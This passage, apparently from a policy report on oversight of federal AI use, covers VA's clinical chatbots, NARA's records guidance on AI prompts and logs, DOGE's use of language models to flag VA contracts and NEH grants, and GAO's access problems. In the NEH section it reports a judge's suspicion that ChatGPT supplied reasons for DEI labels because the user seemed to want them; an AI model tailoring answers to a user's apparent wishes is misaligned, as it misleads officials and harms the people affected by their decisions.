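The argument about responsibility is stronger, because clinicians answer for what they put in a patient's record, regardless of who or what helped write it. But human oversight is already one of the requirements for the scribe, and VA did not treat it as a reason to skip testing and monitoring. A careful doctor might catch an error in one note but could not know that the same prompt was causing the same error at 50 other clinics.

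### Recommendations and follow-up

The inspectors made three recommendations to the Under Secretary for Health, who runs VHA.

| Recommendation | VA's answer | What VA promised |
|---|---|---|
| Review how staff use the chatbots, define permissible clinical uses and decide who oversees them | Agreed in principle | Guidance on clinical use, technical controls and penalties for misuse |
| Evaluate whether the safeguards for tools such as the scribe should apply to the chatbots | Agreed | Testing, impact assessments, monitoring and training for chatbots in clinical use |
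| Build AI risks into patient safety programs and train staff to report problems | Agreed | Educational material and changes to the reporting system |

VA set a target of April 2027 for completing all three recommendations, about 18 months after the review began. VA OIG lists all of them as open. The inspectors did not ask VA to suspend clinical use in the meantime. Their second recommendation is also mild, because VA could evaluate the safeguards, reject them and still comply. VA committed to more than that in its reply. However, the inspectors had pointed out that AI-written notes carry no tag, and in response VA promised only unspecified "transparency mechanisms".

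The four-page January warning contained no recommendations, but it got quicker results. By June VA had given the patient safety center a seat on a committee that assesses AI. The center planned to add an AI category to the error-reporting system, which VA shares with the Pentagon's Defense Health Agency, and to teach staff to recognize and report AI-related errors. It had also supplied safety information for the department's next AI releases. Apart from adding the new category, which also depends on the Defense Health Agency, VA could have taken these steps before the inspectors arrived. The difference seems to be that its leaders, and the congressional committees that received the warning, now had a written account of the problem.

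VA plans to expand its use of AI for clinical notes by extending the scribe to more clinicians under an enterprise contract, according to *VA to gradually expand medical AI scribe following successful pilots* (Robles, 2026). If the scribe replaces the chatbots for writing notes, more of that work will come under the minimum practices. But staff who find the chatbots more convenient may keep using them.

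### The fraud pilot at the Small Business Administration

The Small Business Administration (SBA) case shows that classification can also go wrong when a tool has a clear purpose. In January 2026 the agency signed a $300,000 contract with the data analysis company Palantir for a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic relief loans. SBA published its first AI inventory in March, two months late, and did not include the pilot. In July SBA (2026) announced that it was expanding the work to help "identify, investigate, and help prosecute fraud".

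SBA's inspector general addressed the omission in the September advisory. FedScoop reported that the inspectors considered the pilot high-impact, while SBA managers said it did not qualify, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent. OMB lists fraud detection as a presumed high-impact use, so the managers needed at least to justify their position in writing. SBA accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including a process for collecting every AI use and a better process for identifying high-impact ones. The inspector general will close the recommendations once SBA provides evidence that it has acted on them.

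In both cases the inspectors disagreed with managers about what OMB's rule meant, but could not settle the matter. The SBA inspectors could write that they believed the pilot was high-impact, but the agency still decides. The SBA case also supports having someone inside the agency, because the public inventory did not list the pilot, though the contract and the press release were public.

### What an inspector general can demand

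The Justice Department tried to narrow inspectors general's access to agency records in 2015, when its lawyers concluded that some wiretap, grand jury and credit records were off limits in certain reviews. Congress responded in 2016 with an amendment that entitles them to all agency records unless another statute expressly restricts an inspector general's access. For AI, that right should cover the prompts, outputs, test results and contracts that an agency holds, although the supplier may hold the details of a model's inner workings.

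A right to records is less useful when the agency has not kept any. Nobody had counted the clinical chats or tagged the notes, so VA's inspectors could not get a count or identify the notes by demanding records.

Most agency heads, including the Secretary of Veterans Affairs, cannot stop an inspector general from starting or finishing an audit. The Secretary of Defense can, if the audit requires access to certain information, including sensitive operational plans, intelligence and counterintelligence, and stopping it is necessary to protect national security. The inspector general must then notify congressional committees within 30 days, and the Secretary must give the committees reasons. The heads of the Justice, Treasury and Homeland Security departments have comparable powers over some sensitive reviews. The Director of National Intelligence and the CIA director can also halt work by their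 inspectors general to protect vital national security interests, and must tell the intelligence committees why within seven days.

These powers apply in many of the areas where AI could have the most serious consequences. They would rarely affect an inspector general's review of a chatbot in a military hospital, but they could easily affect a review of a model that helps choose targets. Congress would learn of a formal refusal, but not of a case where an inspector general expected a refusal and chose another subject.

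If an agency does not carry out a recommendation, the inspector general can only keep it open, list it in the office's twice-yearly reports to Congress, and ask for evidence before closing it. For especially serious problems, an inspector general can by law report immediately to the agency head, who must send the report to Congress within seven days. VA OIG states that its findings neither set a standard of care nor establish liability, so they do not give patients a legal claim.

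### Dismissals and the court ruling

On January 24, 2025, the White House personnel office sent more than a dozen inspectors general a two-sentence email removing them because of "changing priorities". Eight of them sued, including Michael Missal of Veterans Affairs, Hannibal Ware of the Small Business Administration and Robert Storch of the Pentagon. They argued that the President had not given Congress 30 days' notice or specific reasons for each removal, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of *Storch v. Hegseth*.

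Congress began requiring detailed reasons for removing inspectors general in 2022, after President Trump dismissed several in his first term citing little more than lost confidence, according to Law & Crime. The Justice Department replied that the President may remove them "at any time and with no preconditions". Its lawyers pointed out that the notice requirement and the removal power are in separate sentences of the law, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general*.

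Judge Ana Reyes ruled on September 24, 2025, that the President had broken the Inspector General Act, but she refused to reinstate the fired inspectors general. She wrote that losing 30 days in office was not irreparable harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025). The President could also give notice and remove them again a month later. She left open whether Congress may constitutionally impose such conditions, and paused the case until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, about the President's power to remove the heads of independent agencies.

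That ruling came in 2026, and in July Reyes told both sides to prepare for summary judgment, which could still result in back pay for the eight or a declaration that their dismissals were unlawful. Other courts are also applying *Slaughter*. *DC Circuit weighs Trump's takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* (Birle, 2026) reported in November on an appeal over the removal of members of two small government boards. In practice, the inspectors general have already lost, because the President has filled several of their posts. The notice requirement may delay a dismissal, but the ruling would not prevent one.

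### Money and independence

OMB writes the AI rules that inspectors general check agencies against, and it also controls the release of their funding. In September 2025 it decided to withhold the 2026 funding for their joint council, which trains staff, sets standards and hosts many of their websites and hotlines. House Democrats Garcia and Raskin (2025) put the amount at $28 million or more and said that dozens of inspector general websites had gone offline. An OMB spokesman told CBS News that inspectors general had become "corrupt, partisan, and in some cases, have lied to the public". Republican senators Collins and Grassley (2025) asked OMB to reverse the decision, and it later did.

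Inspector general offices are also shrinking. The White House's budget request for 2027 would give inspectors general at Cabinet departments 12% less on average than they had in 2024, according to Government Executive's *Inspectors general targeted for funding cuts in Trump’s FY27 budget* (2026). Their staffs had already fallen by about 10% in 2025, and the administration projected a further 9% drop. Congress rejected many of the cuts the President requested for 2026, so the 2027 cuts may not happen. But reviews like the one at VA take months of interviews, and smaller offices will probably do fewer reviews.

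The choice of replacements may matter more than the budget. By April 2026 the Senate had confirmed eight of the President's nominees, most of whom had worked in one of his administrations. *Trump Fired the Watchdogs. Their Replacements Have a Different Mission* (Broadwater, 2026) found that some of the new appointees had directed investigations at alleged fraud in the states instead of at their own agencies. In August, *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’* (Katz, 2026) described canceled reports and deleted web pages. *Inspectors general are facing an identity crisis* (Newhouse, 2026) reported that former leaders of the council have since proposed reforms to protect its independence.

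The AI reviews offer some evidence that inspectors general act independently. VA's inspector general, Cheryl Mason, was a senior adviser to the VA secretary before taking the job, and she has also chaired the council since March 2026. Her office nonetheless published a report that contradicted the department's AI leaders on a central point. The SBA's inspector general challenged a fraud project the agency had been promoting two months earlier. However, neither report was especially damaging to the administration, and there is no public list of reviews that inspectors general decided not to open. Next year, Mason's office will have to judge whether VA's promised guidance is good enough to close the recommendations.

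## The National Archives memo on which AI materials must be kept

VA's inspectors could not count clinical chats because nobody had kept track of them. Federal law requires agencies to document their work, and the National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) regulates what they keep and when they may destroy it. On August 21, 2026, its acting chief records officer, William Fischer, sent agencies NARA's *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026). NARA holds that using an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record. Whether a prompt or an answer becomes one depends on what the agency does with it, for example whether the agency relies on it for a decision, circulates it or builds it into an agency system.

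### What makes AI material a record

Under the Federal Records Act, information in any format is a record if it meets two conditions. An agency made or received it in the course of public business, and the agency either preserved it or it is "appropriate for preservation", as evidence of what the government did or because its contents are useful. Nearly everything an employee types into a chatbot for work meets the first condition, so the difficult question is usually whether it is appropriate for preservation.

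NARA tells agencies to consider whether staff used the material for official business, relied on it in a decision or shared it. It also tells agencies to consider whether they control the material, whether they have built it into their systems, and whether they have a business or legal reason to keep it. NARA doesn't rank these factors or say how many must be present.

The memo's examples are narrower than its factors. A prompt is likely to be a record if someone saves it in an agency system and either circulates it or uses it for official purposes beyond personal convenience. Outputs qualify if staff save them in an agency system and use them for official business. Search results nobody acts on and meeting notes an employee keeps only as a reminder are probably not records.

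An AI answer that shaped a decision but that nobody saved was probably a record, because the law covers material that an agency should have kept. NARA says this applies even if the agency has no policy for that kind of material. But the answer would not be a record going by the memo's examples, so an employee skimming them could easily conclude that it was not.

If a chat stays on the servers of a commercial service such as ChatGPT or Claude, the agency has not necessarily "received" the AI's answers until someone downloads or otherwise captures them for official use.

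NARA applies similar reasoning to audit trails, which log a user's queries and results. In one scenario, an employee researching a white paper turns on the log for her own reference, then changes topic and never uses the results, so the log is likely not a record. In another, an agency logs all its employees' activity, and one person's log becomes a record when the security office copies it to investigate possible misuse. Each agency has "principal responsibility" for these judgments.

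### Transitory and intermediary records

An agency may destroy a federal record only under a schedule that NARA has approved, but needs no schedule to delete a non-record. Much AI material that does count as a record will fall into two short-lived categories, which NARA's *General Records Schedule 5.2* (2023) defines:

- **Transitory records** are those the agency needs only briefly, generally for less than 180 days. It may destroy them once it no longer needs them for business, or at a time it has set in advance.
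- **Intermediary records** exist only to help create a later record. The agency may destroy them once the final record exists or once it no longer needs them for business, whichever is later.

An agency does not have to keep a transitory record for the full 180 days and may delete it the next day. But neither category covers material that the agency needs to meet legal or financial obligations or to "initiate, sustain, evaluate, or provide evidence of decision-making".

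The August memo summarizes the two categories without the condition about decision-making. Under its summary, an agency may also destroy an intermediary record as soon as the later record exists, with no mention of continuing business needs. Both conditions still apply because the schedule is the legal authority for destroying records, but someone who reads only the memo could delete too many records, or delete them too early.

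Some agencies also treat the schedule's retention periods as maximums. In August 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) told staff that it does not authorize keeping these records beyond the periods listed in its schedule.

### One decision under the rules

Suppose an official has to decide which of 200 benefit cases to close. She uploads the files to her agency's chatbot, prompts it to summarize them and flag weak claims, edits the draft, and signs a memo closing 60 cases. The case files were already records and keep their own schedules. The rest of the material would probably be treated as follows:

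| Material | Must it survive? | For how long? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Yes, at least briefly, if she saved it in an agency system and used it for the decision | Until the memo is final and the agency has no further use for it; longer if it is evidence of how she decided |
| Raw output | Yes, on the same terms | The same |
| Audit log | Not unless the agency captures it and uses it for official business | No minimum before then; afterwards, the schedule for that use |
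| Signed memo | Yes | As long as the agency's schedule for that kind of decision requires, which may be years or permanently |

If the official prompted the model to flag everyone who had missed two deadlines but left that test out of her memo, the prompt is evidence of how she chose the 60 cases. That puts it outside the intermediary category, so the agency should keep it with the decision. The same applies to the raw output if she read the summaries instead of the files, because nothing else would show what she knew about each case.

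Her edits may matter too. NARA's *Frequently Asked Questions about GRS 5.2, Transitory and Intermediary Records* (2023) lets agencies discard drafts that have no substantial changes or annotations and are not needed to document the agency's business. Agencies cannot discard an early version as intermediary if its comments show decision-making that is missing from the final version.

If the agency captures the log for an investigation, it keeps the log for as long as the investigation file. For routine system access logs that count as records, the retention periods in the schedules NARA cites range from the end of business use to six years after the user's account closes.

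A careful agency would therefore keep the prompt and the output with the memo, but another could decide that the official's chat was only a temporary convenience and keep just the case files and the memo. NARA does not require the official to disclose in the memo that she used AI, and says the fact that AI was used is "secondary" when choosing a records schedule.

An auditor who had only the files and the memo two years later could still reread the files and find cases that the official should not have closed. But the auditor could not tell whether the model had omitted a document or the official had ignored it. Even if the official remembered the prompt, running it again might not show which had happened if the supplier had since replaced the model.

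### Why an agent's log may matter more

NARA's memo describes five common uses of AI: answering research questions, summarizing documents, writing first drafts, recording meetings and revising text. Each use usually leaves a trace in a person's email or decision memo.

If an agent closed the 60 cases and sent the letters itself, there might be no decision memo. The changed files would show the result, but the log might be the only account of which documents the agent opened, what it did, and in what order.

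The Federal Records Act requires agencies to document their "essential transactions", which ought to include closing a benefit case. However, NARA says that an audit trail does not become a federal record just because it is kept in an AI system. An agency could avoid this problem by copying each agent's log into the case file, but the memo does not tell agencies to do that. NARA says it may issue more guidance as new uses emerge, and some proposed laws would require logs.

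In *FOIA's Future* (2026), Jason Baron of the University of Maryland and Eliot Wilczek, a data engineer, are more explicit about agents, listing their interaction logs among the agency records of coming decades. They want future systems to have audit logs and a way to export material for information requests, and they want agencies to write record-keeping requirements into their AI purchases. Setting these requirements before buying an agent would be easier than reconstructing its actions after a mistake.

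### Records law, information requests and evidence

The Federal Records Act governs which records agencies create, keep and destroy, but it gives outsiders little power to enforce it. In *Kissinger v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1980), the Supreme Court ruled that private parties could not sue under the act to recover records that an official had wrongly removed. Later rulings let private parties challenge an agency's record-keeping policies in some circumstances. The watchdog group American Oversight (2025) sued the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting team, under both the records law and the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). It objected to DOGE's use of Signal messages and Google Docs without adequate safeguards against deletion.

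FOIA gives the public access to material an agency has when a request arrives. Courts ask whether the agency created or obtained the material and controls it, a test that differs slightly from NARA's. A saved chat could therefore be open to a request even if the agency considers it a non-record, though courts have often treated uncirculated personal notes as outside FOIA.

In *Generative AI could raise questions for federal records laws* (EPIC, 2024), Enid Zhou of the Electronic Privacy Information Center questioned whether an agency could search records, such as chats, that OpenAI held on its servers under a Homeland Security contract.

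An agency must preserve relevant evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit, whether or not the material is a federal record. NARA's guidance expressly excludes this duty. If a lawyer for the 60 claimants threatens to sue, the agency must stop deleting the official's prompts, outputs and logs, even if their records schedule allows deletion. A judge can penalize an agency that destroys evidence once the duty applies, but may have no remedy if the agency deleted the chats months before anyone could have expected a dispute.

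Courts can treat AI chats like other evidence. In 2026 a federal judge in New York ruled that attorney-client privilege did not protect a criminal defendant's prompts to Claude, according to *Can the Government Seize Your AI Prompts?* (2026), a video summary by the law firm Dykema. People who challenge agency decisions often have trouble obtaining records in the first place, because judges usually review a file that the agency compiles and seldom order discovery. Plaintiffs in *The Authors Guild v. NEH* (2026) did obtain documents through discovery.

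### Requests for prompts and logs

Journalists at Cascade PBS used Washington state's public records law to obtain city officials' ChatGPT conversations, according to CSDA (2026), an association of local government districts in California. The logs showed staff using the chatbot to draft mayoral letters, policy documents and emails to constituents, and some of its wording appeared in the final versions.

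Federal agencies have also received many Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) requests. Law Street Media's *Over 100 FOIA Requests to Federal Agencies* describes several about Elsa, the Food and Drug Administration's generative AI tool. Democracy Forward, a legal group that often sues the administration, has sent dozens of requests about AI to more than 15 agencies. It later sued the State Department and the Department of Housing and Urban Development over unanswered requests, as it announced in *Administration is Violating Public’s Right to Know How AI is Being Used*.

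The clearest test so far is HUD's response to one of Democracy Forward's requests, which asked how DOGE's team at HUD used AI to find regulations to change or eliminate. Lauren Harper of the Freedom of the Press Foundation reported in July 2026 that HUD withheld more than 100 documents, including AI prompts and what it called "deliberative AI input". HUD relied mostly on FOIA's Exemption 5, which protects candid internal discussion before a decision, and, for some documents, on the presidential communications privilege.

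In *DOGE Used AI for Housing Policy. The Government Won’t Say How* (Elliott, 2026), John Davisson of the Electronic Privacy Information Center objected that computers "are not entitled to candor". That is true, but the employee writing the prompt might be, because a prompt can reveal options that officials are still considering, much as a draft can. The argument for withholding is weaker for the model's answer, and weaker still for standard instructions that staff reuse across many regulations, which look more like a working procedure than a discussion. Since 2016, an agency withholding a record must also reasonably foresee that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects. Harper found no precedent or Justice Department guidance supporting HUD's position.

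Democracy Forward can ask a judge to examine HUD's reasons for withholding its documents because the documents still exist. But if an employee has lawfully deleted the prompts, a requester has nothing to contest.

### NARA's reasons and the objections

NARA's approach follows older practice. Federal rules have long treated uncirculated rough notes, preliminary drafts and personal reminders as non-records. Few people would want an archive of every question an employee asks while getting oriented in a subject, and it would be enormous. Agencies are already struggling with information requests. Baron and Wilczek put the FOIA backlog at 222,328 requests in fiscal year 2024, about three times the 2012 figure. Saving every chat would give FOIA staff more to search and redact, and would expose more personal data in a breach.

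Critics worry most about decisions that leave no record. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026) argue in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* that agencies that fail to create records of their AI interactions effectively shield their decisions from oversight. The Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Are the government’s conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026) contends that the public is entitled to know the prompts, the data and the programming behind an answer. Of these, prompts are the most realistic to demand, since agencies mostly rent their models. Marcum (2026) also complained on social media that NARA had apparently given the public no chance to comment.

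The comparison with rough notes also has limits. Notes record an employee's own thinking, but a chatbot's summary adds material that the employee did not write and may not have checked. If a junior colleague had summarized the 200 files for the official, the summary would have been a document that one employee circulated to another, and she would have relied on it. When a chatbot writes the summary, only one employee sees it, so it is easier to dismiss as a personal note.

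Other public bodies have set different rules. A year before NARA's memo, the U.S. Army (2025) told the owners of its AI systems to capture the records those systems generate and to account for all user interactions, including prompts. The Indiana Archives and Records Administration's *Artificial Intelligence and Records Management* treats any AI interaction in the course of a state employee's duties as a public record, even if it takes place on a personal account. That rule is simpler to apply than NARA's but covers a great deal of trivia, although the state need not keep every public record for long.

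In *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies*, the National Archives of Australia asks agencies to weigh the risks when choosing which outputs to keep, along with their prompts and sources. Under that approach, the official could delete a request to fix the grammar in her memo but would have good reason to keep the prompt used to sort the 200 cases.

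## DOGE's use of language models on grants and contracts

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) was a cost-cutting team in the Executive Office of the President. President Trump created it on January 20, 2025, by renaming the US Digital Service and adding a temporary organization to it, according to MeriTalk. Its staff worked across the executive branch, officially as advisers to agency heads, until DOGE ended on July 4, 2026.

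In March 2025, DOGE staff used OpenAI's models to help choose contracts to cancel at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) and grants to cancel at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH). The prompts from both projects survive, so outsiders can compare what staff asked the models with what officials later said about the decisions.

### The Veterans Affairs contracts tool

An executive order of February 26, 2025, gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. VA had about 76,000 contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in health care or government, joined DOGE's work there on March 17 and had a first version of an AI tool the next day, according to ProPublica (2025). He said nobody could do the review by hand in the time allowed.

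The tool used a model twice on each contract, first to extract details such as the contract number and total value, and then to classify whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one that VA could cancel. Both times, the model received only the first 10,000 characters, or about 2,500 words. OpenAI had models that could process more than 50 times as much text, but Lavingia said he had to use an older one that VA already had under contract.

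The prompt instructed the model to spare work that directly supported patient care and to flag diversity programs, as well as services that VA's own staff could easily take over. The model was also supposed to consider whether prices were reasonable, but it had no information about what the government normally pays. One instruction, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts*, protected medical record systems. In a separate analysis, ProPublica found that the prompt left important terms undefined, including "core medical/benefits" and "necessary consultant".

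The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000 and public databases held the correct figures. It flagged internet service for VA offices because this was "multiple layers removed from direct clinical patient care". It found none of the details it searched for in a contract to maintain the ceiling lifts that hospital staff use to move patients, so it defaulted to classifying the work as administrative and flagged the contract.

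DOGE's revisions made the tool flag contracts more aggressively. ProPublica found that the only clarifications responding to past errors dealt with contracts the model had failed to flag, not those it had flagged wrongly.

The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. ProPublica found at least two dozen of them among VA's cancellations, including one for maintaining a gene sequencer used in cancer research. The tool may not have caused these cancellations, because DOGE was already choosing VA contracts to cancel before Lavingia arrived. VA said it had ended nearly 600 contracts in all. Democratic staff on the Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee later counted 655, and lawmakers complained that VA's lists were incomplete and inaccurate, ProPublica reported.

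Lavingia posted a version of the code online in late March, with the approval of Elon Musk, who then ran DOGE. But contractors and members of Congress could not learn from the code which contracts it had flagged, and VA had not disclosed how large a part AI played, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. In May, Fast Company published an interview with Lavingia about his work. He lost his position the next day, as he recounted in Nextgov's *VA-based DOGE associate gets ‘the boot’ after publicly discussing his work* (2025). ProPublica got the list of flagged contracts from a source and published its findings on June 6, 80 days after Lavingia wrote the tool. Two senators then asked VA's inspector general to investigate, ProPublica reported.

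### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

NEH funds scholarship, museums, archives and public programs. Proposals normally go through peer review, staff recommendations and a council of private citizens before the chair decides. The agency rarely cancels a grant. Adam Wolfson, who had worked there for about two decades, could recall only "a couple" of cancellations, in which the recipients had broken the terms of their grants.

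In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, McMahon (2026), the federal judge who heard the case, used emails, spreadsheets and testimony to reconstruct what happened in 2025. President Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice and "gender ideology". NEH staff went through grants awarded since January 2021 and rated their connection to these subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. On March 12, two DOGE employees in their twenties, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met NEH's leaders. Neither had worked in government or managed grants before. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "melting pot", and sorted the grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

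Fox then gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant that NEH staff had rated "not applicable" and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The prompt required a factual answer of less than 120 characters, with a yes or no followed by a brief explanation. Fox did not define DEI for the model, and he admitted that he was unsure how it understood the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

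Almost every humanities project concerns some group of people or some culture, so it is easy to say that one relates "at all" to DEI. ChatGPT classified a whaling museum's request for an "inclusive" exhibit and a project to digitize old Boston Pops recordings as related to DEI. It did the same for discussions about Chinese American veterans, but not for a program for veterans in West Texas. McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had supplied reasons because the user seemed to want them. Her opinion cites no test of that theory, and the broad question alone could explain many of the answers.

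Fox copied the answers word for word into the spreadsheets that DOGE used to choose grants. From April 1 to 3, recipients of more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, received termination notices. Only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived. DOGE had labeled 1,057 of the canceled grants as DEI, though McMahon does not say how many of those ChatGPT alone had flagged. DOGE canceled hundreds of others without the label, so a grant could be canceled even if ChatGPT had answered "no".

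### How the court came to see the prompts

The plaintiffs could sue without knowing about ChatGPT because the termination notices proved the concrete injury they needed for standing. Three scholarly associations sued on May 1, 2025, and the Authors Guild and seven grant recipients followed on May 12. McMahon accepted that the recipients had lost money and that the associations could sue on behalf of members who had. She dismissed broader claims about NEH's staff cuts, closed programs and future funding. Someone whose file a model had misread, but who never received a notice or lost a payment, would have found it much harder to establish standing.

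The government also argued that the case belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, which handles contract disputes with the government. McMahon kept the case because the plaintiffs relied on the Constitution and the limits of DOGE's authority, not on the terms of their grants.

McMahon first issued a preliminary injunction, which suspended the cancellations and stopped NEH from committing the money elsewhere. At that stage she had no details of DOGE's role or its use of ChatGPT. She thought the plaintiffs would probably win their free speech claim, but that they had not yet shown DOGE had acted without legal authority.

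The administrative record, the file an agency compiles for a judge, should include everything the decision-makers considered, directly or indirectly. The government submitted 27 documents, all from NEH, and none mentioned generative AI or explained how the grants were chosen.

On December 18, 2025, McMahon ruled that the 27 documents the government had produced were not the whole record. She ordered the government to complete it and allowed the plaintiffs to seek discovery from everyone involved in the decision. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, including material on the keyword searches and ChatGPT. McMahon later wrote that the government had misrepresented the first 27 documents as complete and had not made a good-faith search.

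The plaintiffs' lawyers also took depositions from Fox, Cavanaugh, Wolfson and Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chairman at the time. Fox said he had done nothing to prevent ChatGPT from discriminating by race when it applied the term DEI. McDonald said he had not known that Fox used ChatGPT, and that he did not consider AI an appropriate way to choose which grants to terminate.

Some evidence was lost because officials had used Signal with messages set to delete automatically. McMahon criticized the government's efforts to preserve evidence but refused to penalize the government. The plaintiffs had won without the messages and had not proved that anyone deleted them to keep them out of the case. If officials had also deleted the spreadsheets, the plaintiffs might never have learned what Fox asked ChatGPT.

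The public learned of the ChatGPT process from a court filing on March 6, 2026, according to ASALH's *ACLS, AHA, and MLA File Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Fox runs grant descriptions through ChatGPT |
| April 1–3, 2025 | DOGE sends the termination notices |
| May 1 and 12, 2025 | Associations and grant recipients sue |
| December 18, 2025 | McMahon orders a fuller record and allows discovery |
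| March 6, 2026 | Plaintiffs file the evidence about ChatGPT |
| May 7, 2026 | McMahon rules for the plaintiffs |

The public learned of the prompt about 11 months after the cancellations, and a ruling came after 13 months. The leak at VA was much faster, but it produced no sworn testimony or court order.

### What the court held

McMahon ruled against the government on three grounds. She held that Congress had given DOGE no authority over NEH grants. She also held that canceling grants because of their perceived viewpoint, or their association with the Biden administration, violated the First Amendment, and that using race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics to choose which grants to cancel violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection.

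The government tried to separate itself from ChatGPT's classifications, but McMahon held that AI-generated classifications become the government's own once it adopts them for official action. She did not forbid agencies from using AI to review grants. She also objected to Fox's keyword searches, and DOGE would have lacked authority even if its staff had read every application by hand.

She ordered the government to rescind the notices, inform every affected recipient, and not cancel the same grants again on similar grounds. She did not order it to pay anyone, so recipients who want money may need to bring a separate case in the Court of Federal Claims. For some recipients, the ruling also came too late to carry out their original plans. Katalin Balog, a philosopher, said NEH had required her to take leave from teaching for a fellowship that covered 2025, and that year was over before the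 court ruled. Just after the decision, it was unclear whether the government would appeal, according to the Free Speech Center at Middle Tennessee State University.

### The defense that people made the final decisions

VA said that its contracting experts and senior staff reviewed contracts several times before canceling any, and called the exercise a "commonsense precedent". Lavingia said that no contract ended "without human review" and that VA staff corrected the wrong dollar values. He told ProPublica he would never recommend that anyone simply run his code and follow its output.

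The numbers partly support this, since VA's total cancellations came to less than a third of the contracts the tool flagged. But VA has not shown who reviewed the flagged contracts or what they read. Employees told ProPublica that they could not see who made the final decisions. Before Lavingia arrived, some had only hours, and no more than 255 characters, to defend a contract that DOGE wanted to cancel. People probably reviewed the list, but there is little evidence of how carefully.

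The evidence from NEH is much better, and it contradicts the government's account. Government lawyers maintained that McDonald had made the decisions, and McDonald testified that he "was the final decider". But on April 1, 2025, he had asked Fox to spare grants whose listed rationale showed no DEI component, and conceded that "it's your decision on whether to discontinue funding any of the projects". Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox rejected the recommendation. Fox sent the notices from an address outside NEH, with a signature that McDonald said he had not typed.

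Fox described ChatGPT's answers as an "intermediary step", but the government could not identify any grant that he had kept after disagreeing with ChatGPT's rationale. Under oath, he also defended some of the answers. For example, he agreed that a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, in which a white mob killed Black Americans in Louisiana in 1873, was DEI because it was "focused on a singular race".

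Fox and Cavanaugh made the final decisions at NEH in the sense that they chose the question for the model, accepted its answers and sent the notices. But they lacked the authority to decide and had read only short descriptions of the projects. An auditor would learn more from how often reviewers overruled the model, and what they had read when they did, than from the fact that a person was involved.

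The government also argued that a new administration may change priorities and cut waste. McMahon accepted that it may do so for future grants, within the limits Congress has set. She found no evidence that DOGE had compared the merit of the projects it canceled with that of any others.

### GAO's reports and what it can do about a refusal

GAO published two reports in August 2026 on DOGE's staff and claimed savings. They are not about its use of AI, but they show how much basic information the auditors had trouble getting.

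GAO's *DOGE Information on Personnel and Ethics Activities* (2026) identified 206 people who had held DOGE positions in the Executive Office of the President between January 20, 2025, and January 31, 2026. At least 128 of them had left by then, according to Defense One's *How many worked for DOGE?* (2026). GAO's count probably leaves out Fox and Cavanaugh, because GSA employed them.

GAO (2026) said ten agencies gave it the information it requested late or not at all, so it could not establish who had held DOGE positions there or whether those people had completed required training and financial disclosures. The training included records management, which matters for staff who put government business into chatbots. The White House also refused to give GAO copies of financial disclosure reports, according to NOTUS's *Congress’ Watchdog Is Still Struggling to Get Answers on DOGE*.

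The second report examined the "Wall of Receipts", DOGE's public list of savings from canceled contracts, grants and leases. GAO (2026) reported that DOGE did not respond to requests for information or interviews, so the auditors relied on public data and on officials at other agencies. GAO recommended that the list prominently display its known data problems, and DOGE sent no comments.

GAO can learn much more when an agency cooperates. When it reviewed DOGE's access to systems at the National Labor Relations Board, GAO examined access request forms and approval messages and interviewed staff. But agencies now refuse often enough that GAO's leaders told employees in 2026 of "significant access issues" at several of them, according to NOTUS's *The Trump Administration Keeps Ghosting Its Congressional Watchdog* (2026). Agencies also withheld records from a separate inquiry into how DOGE handled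 sensitive data, according to a Washington Post report summarized in beSpacific's *Agencies won’t hand over records for investigation into how DOGE accessed data*.

Under federal law, if an agency refuses to give GAO records, the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, can send it a formal demand. The agency has 20 days to answer. If it still withholds the records, GAO can report the refusal to the President, the Attorney General, OMB's director and Congress. After another 20 days, GAO can sue in federal court in Washington.

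The President or OMB's director can block that lawsuit by certifying that the Freedom of Information Act would allow the agency to withhold the record as internal deliberation or law enforcement material, and that disclosure could substantially impair the government's operations. The Department of Housing and Urban Development has called some of DOGE's AI prompts deliberative, so a certification could plausibly cover prompts like Fox's.

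A judge dismissed GAO's only access lawsuit in 2002. Congress passed a law in 2017 reaffirming GAO's authority to sue, but GAO has not tested that authority in court. GAO can also ask Congress for help. Representative Richard Neal, a Democrat who had requested the personnel report, accused the administration of "refusing to answer basic questions", but he could not issue a subpoena himself because he was in the minority.

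## The congressional auditors' review of the Pentagon's AI safeguards

GAO got much more cooperation from the Pentagon than from DOGE. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a report dated October 14, 2026, examines whether the department follows its own guidance on safe and trustworthy AI. Officials answered a survey, shared progress records and admitted some gaps. Most parts of the department had begun to set up safeguards, but the office that supports them had filled only three of its ten authorized posts.

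The Senate Armed Services Committee requested the review in its 2024 report on the annual defense bill. GAO worked on it from September 2024 to October 2026.

### What "Responsible AI" meant, and how it changed

In February 2020 the Secretary of Defense adopted five ethical principles for the department's use of AI:

- **Responsible.** Staff exercise judgment and care, and answer for how they use AI.
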